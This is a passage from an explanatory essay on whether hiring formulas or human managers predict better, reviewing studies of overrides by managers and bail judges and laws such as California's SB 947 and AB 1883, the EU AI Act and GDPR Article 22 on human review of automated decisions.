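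They also think that objective ignorance helps keep intuition popular. Many executives would give up their own judgement only for an algorithm that was nearly perfect, and no algorithm will be in an uncertain world. This holds the algorithm to a standard that the executives don't meet themselves. An employer should ask whether the algorithm or the executives make fewer or less serious mistakes, even if both make a lot.

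### Can anyone know the limit?

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to talk of limits altogether. They argue that an outcome is only ever hard to predict from a particular set of information. They distinguish *epistemic* error, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could in principle be removed, from *aleatoric* error, which comes from true randomness. Nobody can tell from a failed prediction how much of the error was random. So nobody can know that they've reached the limit, since someone might later measure a new cue, or measure an old one better.

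Yan and Rahal worry that if researchers declare lives unpredictable, governments may give up on predictions that could help them prevent harm. They give the example of epigenetic data, which show how the body switches genes on and off. Scientists have only recently been able to collect these data on a large scale.

Newer methods can improve on some earlier results. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) described the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey as lists of events in ordinary language, such as finishing school, marrying or changing jobs, and trained a language model on these lists. Given part of someone's life, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model.

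Most of that improvement was in timing. The language model predicted the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, only slightly better than the best conventional model, at 58.2%. Some events are also easy to predict from the one before, since people who start military service nearly always finish it. Liu and colleagues didn't try to predict how well anyone would do a job. In the Dutch competition, a language model trained on people's life histories scored .57, slightly below the best conventional model's .59, so a method that greatly improves some predictions may not improve others.

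As Yan and Rahal point out, low accuracy today doesn't prove that an outcome will always be unpredictable. But an employer has to decide with the information it can get now. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a rough estimate of the limit on predictability is useful. There's little point in paying for a better algorithm if existing predictions are already close to that limit, and no point in planning around next month's forecast if forecasts are only accurate enough to act on for the next ten days.

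It makes sense for an employer to try the cheap improvements first, such as asking better questions, using the answers consistently and checking whether the predictions for last year's hires came true. If adding thousands of records then doesn't improve the predictions, the employer probably needs a different kind of information, or has to accept the uncertainty and review new staff more often.

Some information will remain unavailable because employers shouldn't have it. To predict in January that candidate 5's boss would resign in March, a company might have needed to read the boss's private messages or know about his marriage. This might have improved the prediction, but most people would rather work for a company that respects their privacy, even if it sometimes predicts wrongly.

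## Whether a human reviewer makes an algorithm more accurate

A manager who knows that a candidate's future boss is about to resign has a reason to overrule the hiring formula. Whether such overrides make hiring more accurate depends on how often managers are right when they disagree with the formula.

Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified disagreement with a formula. A formula that has usually been right about a certain man predicts that he will go to the cinema this week, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, however good its record. Bishop and Trout (2002) oppose most overruling of formulas, but in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* they call this a legitimate worry.

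The example is convincing because a broken leg is rare, easy to check and almost decisive. The formula can't have learned about it if nobody in the past data had one. A flat voice at an interview, by contrast, is common, hard to judge and at best weakly related to performance. The manager's doubts about candidate 5 therefore have little in common with knowledge of a broken leg, though they may feel similar to the manager.

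### When an override helps

Overrides affect accuracy only in the cases where the person and the formula disagree. If the prediction is yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. Let n be the number of overrides and h the person's hit rate, meaning the share of overrides that are correct. The person then fixes nh of the formula's mistakes and adds n(1 − h) new ones, so the number of correct predictions changes by

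nh − n(1 − h) = n(2h − 1)

This is positive only if h is above one half.

Suppose a formula predicts whether each of 100 candidates would do well, and is right about 70 of them. A manager overrides 10 of its predictions. The number of correct predictions rises to 74 if 7 of the overrides are correct, but falls to 68 if only 4 are.

The manager with 4 correct overrides did better than chance. The formula is wrong 30% of the time, so someone who overrode 10 predictions at random would catch only 3 of its mistakes on average, and the total would fall to 66. A manager can therefore have real insight into where the formula goes wrong and still make its predictions worse by acting on it.

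The threshold changes if some mistakes cost more than others. If a correct override gains G and a mistaken one loses L, overriding pays when hG > (1 − h)L, or

h > L/(G + L)

Suppose hiring a bookkeeper who embezzles costs an employer ten times as much as turning away an honest applicant. A manager who rejects applicants on suspicion of dishonesty then saves the employer money if more than one in eleven of those suspicions is right. But the employer could also account for these costs by having the formula reject anyone whose risk is high enough.

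To reverse the formula's prediction, the manager's evidence has to bring the candidate's chance of doing well below 50%. Suppose the formula gives candidate 5 a 70% chance. Among people with her scores, 20% of those who would do well sound flat at interviews, compared with 30% of those who would do badly. Out of 100 such people, 14 would sound flat and do well, and 9 would sound flat and do badly. Her chance of doing well is therefore 14/23, or about 61%. The manager is right to count the flat voice against her but wrong to override the formula, because an override treats any doubt as if it were as decisive as a broken leg.

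### Managers who hired against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms bought an online test of skills, personality and cognitive ability that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. While the test was in use, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

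The main outcome was how long people stayed, which mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training. Offices adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires made with and without it. Testing increased the time people stayed by about 25%. Managers who had the test therefore did better than managers without it, even though they were free to ignore it.

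Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only because they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

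Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job there later, so we can compare them with the people hired ahead of them. Greens who had to wait stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Greens who had to wait stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and yellows who had to wait stayed about 12% longer than those reds.

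Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. But at the six firms with records of output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, which is an important gap in the study. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would look as if they had ignored the test. This is less likely in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the result held in those groups. The study also compared managers with each other, not with a rule that hired strictly by colour, so we can't learn from it exactly what such a rule would have achieved.

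These jobs were very different from candidate 5's. The workers did one simple task on their own, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues think managers' private information may be more valuable in complex jobs. That's plausible, but feedback is slower and less clear in those jobs, so managers have less chance to learn which of their impressions to trust.

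### Judges who overruled a risk score

The most careful measurement of overrides comes from bail courts, where judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as missed court dates or new arrests. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

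A judge might overrule the algorithm just because they are more lenient, which isn't a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

This comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as nobody knows how an applicant who wasn't hired would have performed. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Their cases show roughly how such defendants behave as a group. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant below a given score had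 been released.

Judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points. The 90% estimate is firmer, falling only to 87% under the most favourable assumptions about the judges.

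The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar defendants. Skill seems to explain their results better than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. Years of experience didn't predict who these judges were, but former police officers were less likely to be among them.

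Angelova and colleagues modelled the judges' decisions using only the information the algorithm had, much as lens model researchers do. The better judges were more accurate than the models of their own decisions, which suggests that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked, while the worse judges were less accurate than their models. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after handling an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

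Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Much of the information the better judges used must therefore have already been in writing. The city could try adding that information to the algorithm, so that defendants who came before the other judges would benefit too.

Most employers have far too little data to identify their best managers and let only them overrule the formula. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to rely on. To show that a manager's overrides are right 60% of the time rather than 50%, an employer would need the outcomes of about 100 overrides. At five overrides a year, that would take 20 years, and the employer would never learn how the people the manager rejected would have performed.

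### Too much trust and too little

Accuracy also depends on whether people overrule the algorithm at the right times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that found people trusting algorithms both too little and too much. In *algorithm aversion*, people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it's still more accurate than a person. In *algorithm appreciation*, people without special expertise give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. In *automation bias*, people accept an algorithm's output without noticing errors they had the information to catch.

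A reviewer might therefore reject good recommendations after one memorable failure and accept bad ones at other times. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, people who monitored an algorithm were *less* likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. But other evidence suggests that reviewers can catch errors. Staff at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was incorrect, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

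People also respond to recommendations for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people as the vote approached, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

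Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university, with 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions round. They trained two models to predict admission from the university's past decisions. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. If the officers relied heavily on the scores, applicants would have had a clear advantage when the officers saw the higher of the two scores.

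The advantage was small. Where the models disagreed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of .42 percentage points has a standard error of .33, so it may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on the officers' decisions.

This rules out unquestioning deference, but not a moderate influence. The 95% interval runs up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's 4% chance by more than a quarter. In nearly three quarters of the disagreements, the two scores were only one or two points apart, so the officers often had little reason to react differently.

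The experiment also didn't test accuracy, because there's no agreed criterion for a correct admissions decision. Officers who never looked at the scores would have produced the same result. They would have protected applicants from the quirks of a particular model but gained nothing from what the model got right.

### Testing for private information

A manager who claims to know things that a formula leaves out may be right and still predict less accurately than the formula, because they combine the evidence badly. Comparing overall accuracy therefore can't settle the claim. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose a test that separates whether the manager has useful extra information from how well they combine the evidence.

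1. Find pairs of cases that look the same, or nearly the same, to the algorithm.
2. Measure how closely the person's judgements match what happened.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the person's two judgements. Measure the match again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times.

If the person used only the data given to the algorithm, swapping their judgements between cases with identical data should not change, on average, how well the judgements match the outcomes. If the real judgements match the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions do, the person probably had information that the algorithm didn't.

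For example, a manager might have preferred one person in each of 10 pairs of employees who had identical scores when they applied. If the manager knew nothing beyond the scores, they would have a 50% chance of preferring the one who later performed better in each pair, and about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of doing so in at least 9 of the 10.

Alur, Laine and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors were using helpful information that the score left out. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives blood-thinning drugs as an example of what doctors may consider and the score doesn't.

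A positive result shows that the person knows something that this particular algorithm wasn't given. If the hospital added blood thinners to the score, the doctors' advantage might shrink or disappear. The result also doesn't show that the doctors should overrule the score, because they may be like the manager who was right in only 4 of 10 overrides. And if the paired cases aren't quite identical, the person may be responding to small differences that the algorithm could have used too.

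Identical pairs are rare when there are many cues, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, sort cases into groups within which no available model can usefully predict the outcome. In each group, they fit a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement. If the judgement is useless there, its weight is zero.

If it is useful, we can say how much error it removes. A regression on one cue reduces the average squared error by the squared covariance of cue and outcome, divided by the variance of the cue. When judgements lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 1/4, so the reduction is at least

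4 × (covariance of judgement and outcome)²

Suppose half the people in a group do well, and the manager says yes to half of them and is right 60% of the time. The covariance is .05, so the squared error falls from .25 to .24. That gain is small, but following the manager would also improve the yes-or-no predictions, because the manager is right more than half the time. Weak private information is most useful where the formula's predictions are no better than a coin toss.

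Alur, Raghavan and Shah found that algorithms were often better than doctors on average at finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but that doctors' judgements could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could identify these patients in advance and ask a doctor about them.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers who choose which students to help. Lee and colleagues report the paper's estimate that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in about two thirds of their interventions. This is weaker evidence of private information than a successful prediction would be, because an adviser's help may itself change how the student does. That would link help to outcomes even if the adviser had picked students at random.

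### Deferring or combining

Bishop and Trout think people should almost never override a formula's result. They cite studies, mostly from the 1960s and 1980s, in which experts saw a formula's prediction and could override it. The experts found more exceptions than there really were, and they predicted less accurately than if they had followed the formula. Bishop and Trout would allow an override only in very unusual circumstances, for example when researchers have found that an extra cue would improve the formula and the expert can take it into account. Dawes's division of labour, in which people choose and code the cues and the formula combines them, also leaves little room for people to review the result.

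Ilan Yaniv and Robin Hogarth are more optimistic about using people and models together. In *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, they argue that which is more accurate depends on how much contextual information there is and who has it. Because the two have different strengths, combining their predictions can be better than using either alone.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because combining two predictions isn't the same as letting a person overrule a formula. For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues found validities of .44 for formulas and .28 for experts. The table uses these figures to show how the validity of a combination depends on how closely the two sets of predictions agree.

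| Correlation between expert and formula | Formula alone | Simple average of the two | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .44 | .42 | .45 |
| .2 | .44 | .46 | .48 |

If the expert relies mostly on information the formula already uses, a simple average of their predictions is less accurate than the formula alone, and even the best weights barely help. If the expert draws on different evidence, the combination is clearly more accurate. Yaniv and Hogarth are right, then, about managers who have context that the formula lacks. But these gains come from giving the expert's opinion a fixed weight, whereas the managers and judges in the override studies decided case by case how much their own opinion should count.

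Experiments with AI have had similar results. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone. Together they tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating something, such as text. They also tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

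Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little direct evidence about today's language models. If the last pattern still holds, reviewers will find it harder to improve accuracy as models get better, because the AI will more often outperform them.

### Four jobs for a person

A person can choose the cues, rate a cue that the formula then uses, override the result or hear appeals. The table compares these roles for judgements about feelings and about job performance.

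| The person's job | Job performance | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cues | Well supported | Well supported, especially choosing to ask people directly |
| Rating a cue | Well supported | Most promising when the rater knows the person |
| Overriding the result | Usually lowers accuracy | Little reason to expect a gain from a stranger |
| Hearing appeals | Promising for factual errors, but the override studies didn't test it | Promising when the person has no reason to mislead |

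For job performance, the evidence favours having people choose and rate the cues. The structured interview, the best single predictor in Sackett and colleagues' estimates, is usually rated by people. Bishop and Trout also describe a rule that predicts whether electroshock treatment will work using a clinician's rating of how much insight patients have into their condition.

Pugnana and colleagues use an example to explain why entering a person's knowledge into the formula can be better than handing that person the decision. In a version adapted to hiring, a new employee may perform well or badly and may stay or leave, and all four combinations are equally likely. The formula predicts performance perfectly but has no information about who will leave, while the manager knows who will leave but nothing about performance. Each can therefore predict the full outcome correctly only half the time.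 An employer who uses the formula to choose which of them makes each prediction will also be right only half the time. But if the manager enters whether the person will stay, the formula predicts every outcome correctly.

Handing a case to the manager often discards the information in the formula's prediction. Managers' time is also limited. Pugnana and colleagues show that when managers can answer only a fixed number of questions, it is best to ask about the cases where their answers should reduce the expected error most. A manager's opinion is usually more useful for a candidate with a 50% chance of doing well than for one with a 95% chance.

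An employer that still wants to allow overrides could limit them to cases where the manager writes down a specific fact that somebody else can check, that the formula doesn't include and that would change the prediction for anyone it applied to. A manager could cite the fact that an employee has accepted another job, but not an impression that she seemed flat. The employer should also record every override and check later, where it can, whether the manager's prediction or the formula's was right.

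Unlike overrides, appeals start with the person who has most reason to notice a mistake. Candidate 5 would know if the employer had mixed up her test with someone else's, or if the fire alarm went off halfway through it. The employer can then correct the score or repeat the test and run the formula again, so nobody has to guess how much the mistake mattered. Appeals can get a good candidate hired, but they won't reveal a bad hire, because only rejected applicants have a reason to appeal. Applicants may also exaggerate, so a reviewer who accepts every excuse could easily have a hit rate below one half.

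The override studies measured outcomes such as how long people stayed in a job, so they are less direct evidence about feelings. Strangers did poorly at judging how aroused speakers felt, so a reviewer who has only the same recording as the program probably adds little. A close friend may add more, and the person concerned has the best private information. If a program labels an employee as bored and she says she slept badly, her answer should usually outweigh both the program's label and her manager's opinion. Such an answer deserves less weight at a job interview, where people have a reason to hide boredom.

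## Laws that require a human decision and reasons beyond accuracy

Managers and judges who overruled an algorithm usually predicted less accurately than it did. There may still be good reasons to want a person to decide, and some would hold even if every formula predicted better than every manager.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, retells the story of a Mr Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working at his office. He then lost access to every computer system, and eventually someone escorted him out of the building. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause. It had laid off his previous manager, who hadn't renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, so the system had dismissed him. Diallo got his job back but lost three weeks'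 pay.

Diallo needed somebody with the authority to stop the process and a duty to explain it. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't have helped, because no prediction went wrong.

But an employer can name a responsible person who controls nothing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Suppose a reviewer has to confirm 200 disciplinary decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. When one turns out to be wrong, her name is on it, so her employer can blame her and not the executives who bought the system and set her workload.

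That could be worse than having no reviewer. Accountability requires someone who can change the system or switch it off, but that person doesn't have to approve each decision.

### A hearing and reasons

People often want to tell someone their side before losing a job, and may find a bad result easier to accept if that person listened. A program can record what they say, but many people wouldn't regard that as a hearing.

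A hearing can be unfair to people who aren't there, though. If candidate 5 persuades the manager, candidate 1 may lose the job without knowing there was anything to argue about. Confident speakers would also gain at the expense of shy ones. The case for a hearing is stronger in firing than in hiring, because usually nobody else loses when an employee keeps their job.

The person judged may also want reasons they can dispute. A written rule usually provides these better than a manager who says a candidate "wasn't the right fit", which may not be the real reason. A language model's explanation of its own score may not be the real reason either. Simple rules therefore meet this need better than opaque judgement by a human or a machine.

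A challenge to the scoring rule itself does need a person. Candidate 5 might accept that the employer added up her scores correctly but object that the interview shouldn't count twice. Someone would then have to defend the rule or change it.

### One error at many employers

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not be a serious wrong, but that it becomes one when the same system shuts a person out of many jobs.

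Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's manager independently has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. On average she gets three wrongful rejections, but the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose all ten employers buy the same program, which wrongly rejects only 20% of good applicants and gives each applicant the same result everywhere. The average falls to two wrongful rejections, but the more accurate program shuts one good applicant in five out of all ten jobs, a harm the managers almost never caused.

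Managers' errors aren't independent, however. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of rejecting someone with a certain accent, that person has a 35% chance of being rejected by all ten. There is a good argument for variety, but employers could also get it by using different programs, or by choosing at random between applicants with similar scores. A human reviewer at each company won't help much if all the reviewers follow the same program's score.

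### Firing and discipline in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. It covers systems that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human discretion. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which sets these rules:

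- An employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The human can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
- If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
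- The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. If the employee asks, the employer must also describe the employee's own data that the system used.

The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and each violation carries a $500 penalty. The law gives employees no right to sue, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). National Law Review expects some may try anyway, through another California law that lets workers enforce the labor code.

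The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could argue that a risk score was only one factor in a manager's decision, and then nobody would have to corroborate the score. The law makes that argument harder by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that a system was part of a decision to discipline an employee, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

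SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it could help candidate 5 only if she got the job. National Law Review describes SB 7, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, as applying to almost all employment decisions, including hiring, but only some of its provisions covered hiring. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) shows that employers using an automated system would have had to tell applicants, and couldn't have made customer ratings its main input. The bill would have required human review only for discipline, termination and "deactivation", such as cutting a driver off from an app. Neither bill would have required a human to decide whom to hire.

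In his veto message, Newsom objected to what he called unfocused notification requirements and to the restriction on customer ratings. He thought the ratings could help employers reward good work. SB 947 dropped the restriction and the duty to notify people, including applicants, before using a system. Business groups still opposed it, arguing that the cost of compliance and lawsuits would discourage tools that might reduce bias.

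The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes cases that worried lawmakers. Some hiring tools gave applicants higher scores for wearing glasses or sitting in front of more books. One journalist got consistently high scores despite answering a question by reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. Cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result.

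A reviewer who watched the journalist's interview would surely have noticed the German, but nobody looking at one applicant's score could tell that glasses had raised it slightly. Finding that requires running the same interview through the tool with and without the glasses. Several of the committee's best examples therefore support testing a tool before using it, and they concern hiring, which the law does not cover.

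### Programs that infer emotions

Newsom also signed AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous system. An earlier version also banned inferences from the way people walk, but the enacted one doesn't.

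The safety exception is hard to interpret. Under it, the section does not prohibit using a workplace surveillance tool "to ensure safety" or in some other way that the ban doesn't cover. An employer might read this as permission to monitor drivers for anger, since angry drivers can cause crashes. A court might instead decide that it covers only ordinary safety equipment, such as a camera that checks whether people are wearing helmets. National Law Review also describes the scope of the exception as an open question. A separate exemption covers some aircraft, defence and space work under federal rules or contracts.

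Article 5 of the EU's AI Act similarly prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS (2026), a law firm, says that the Act's bans have been enforceable since 2 February 2025. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission read the emotion ban as covering job applicants as well as staff, but only where the system uses biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The Commission also interpreted the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't call general monitoring of stress a medical use. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system that detects sleepy drivers doesn't need an exception.

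In the EU, a program that labelled candidate 5 "bored" from her voice at the interview would probably be illegal, but the ban wouldn't apply to one that made the same guess from a transcript. California's ban, AB 1883, wouldn't protect her at the interview, but once she was an employee, it would cover both programs if her employer used them to monitor her, because its definition of surveillance includes collecting communications.

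Neither ban stops the manager from writing "bored" next to her name. This would be strange if the bans were meant only to prevent wrong guesses, because people also judge strangers' feelings badly, and faces are weak evidence for anyone. The AI Act's preamble mentions both the poor reliability of these systems and the imbalance of power at work. A manager sees an employee some of the time, whereas a camera can record every expression for 30 months. Someone might reasonably object to that even if the system's readings were always accurate, and perhaps object more strongly if they were.

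### European rules on automated decisions

The AI Act classes most AI systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring staff as high-risk. Article 14 requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The overseer should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, this would rule out making reviewers responsible for decisions they can't control.

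These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses on the Act's own list, which includes employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products, such as machinery.

When a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role. The amendment didn't explicitly postpone this article, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it may have little effect before December 2027.

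A simple sum of test and interview scores probably isn't an AI system under the EU's AI Act, because the preamble excludes programs that only apply rules written by people. But Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. European privacy regulators require the person involved to have real authority to change the result, so a recruiter who clicks "reject" whenever the program recommends it doesn't make the decision human. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that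 calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants.

The GDPR makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Regulators accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a program to draw up a shortlist. When an employer relies on a contract or consent, a human need not take part in every decision, but the applicant can ask for human intervention afterwards, express their point of view and contest the decision.

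In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the exception much easier to use. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that draft.

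The proposal was part of the same package as the AI Act amendment, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two parts had "diverged sharply". Negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI part on 7 May, and it became law in July. The privacy part was not yet law, so the original Article 22 appears to still apply.

### What the rules expect of a reviewer

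Some of these rules work only if a reviewer can recognise a bad output. Others benefit people even if predictions don't improve.

| Rule | Depends on a reviewer catching errors? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947: a human must corroborate the output | Yes | July 2027 |
| SB 947: written notice and a description of the employee's data | No | July 2027 |
| AB 1883: no AI surveillance of employees' emotions | No | January 2027 |
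| AI Act: no inferring emotions at work | No | February 2025 |
| AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | Yes | December 2027 |
| GDPR: no solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Partly | May 2018 |
| GDPR: a right to be heard and to contest some decisions | Partly | May 2018 |

The GDPR rows are marked "partly" because a person may value a hearing for its own sake, but contesting a decision is useful only if the reviewer can tell when the complaint is justified.

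A legislator could believe that formulas predict better than managers and still vote for every rule in the table. The Assembly committee comes close to claiming that algorithms can't match human judgement when it says automated systems can fail to "accurately account for the complexity of human behavior", but none of the rules depends on that claim. To support the rules marked "yes", however, a legislator would also have to believe that a person checking the output improves the decision, and that belief needs evidence.

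Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan's School of Information, thinks the evidence is mostly against requiring human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that such policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

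Green's criticism applies well to parts of Article 14. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still be unable to resist it, and a reviewer with full authority to override scores may override the wrong ones.

A defender of SB 947 can reply that the bill requires the reviewer to find support for the decision, not just sign it, and that the employer can't use the output without that support. Suppose a system accuses 100 employees of breaking a rule, and 60 of them did. The reviewer checks each case against independent evidence, such as witness interviews, that is right 80% of the time for both guilty and innocent employees. The reviewer will confirm 48 of the 60 correct accusations and 8 of the 40 false ones, so the employer will make the right decision in 80 cases, compared with 60 without the review.

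The duty can be worthwhile even if the reviewer's evidence is much weaker. If that evidence is right only 60% of the time, the reviewer confirms 36 correct accusations and 16 false ones. The employer is still right in 60 cases, but it punishes 16 innocent people instead of 40, and 24 guilty people go unpunished. Anyone who thinks firing an innocent person is worse than keeping a guilty one should prefer this result. SB 947 builds in that preference by letting the reviewer block a punishment but not add one.

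This reply depends on the evidence being independent, and the enacted law doesn't require that. The versions that the Senate and Assembly committees analysed in April and June required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation". The final text lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output. For a van driver, that might be enough if the data include the video, because the reviewer can see the other car cutting in. If the reviewer sees only the log entry "harsh braking, 14:02", it will seem to confirm the accusation every time. All 40 innocent employees would then be punished, and each would get a letter stating that a human had corroborated the result.

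An employer could find out which kind of review it has by adding some accusations it knows are false to the reviewer's cases and counting how many the reviewer confirms. That would provide some of the evidence Green asks for, but SB 947 doesn't require employers to collect it.
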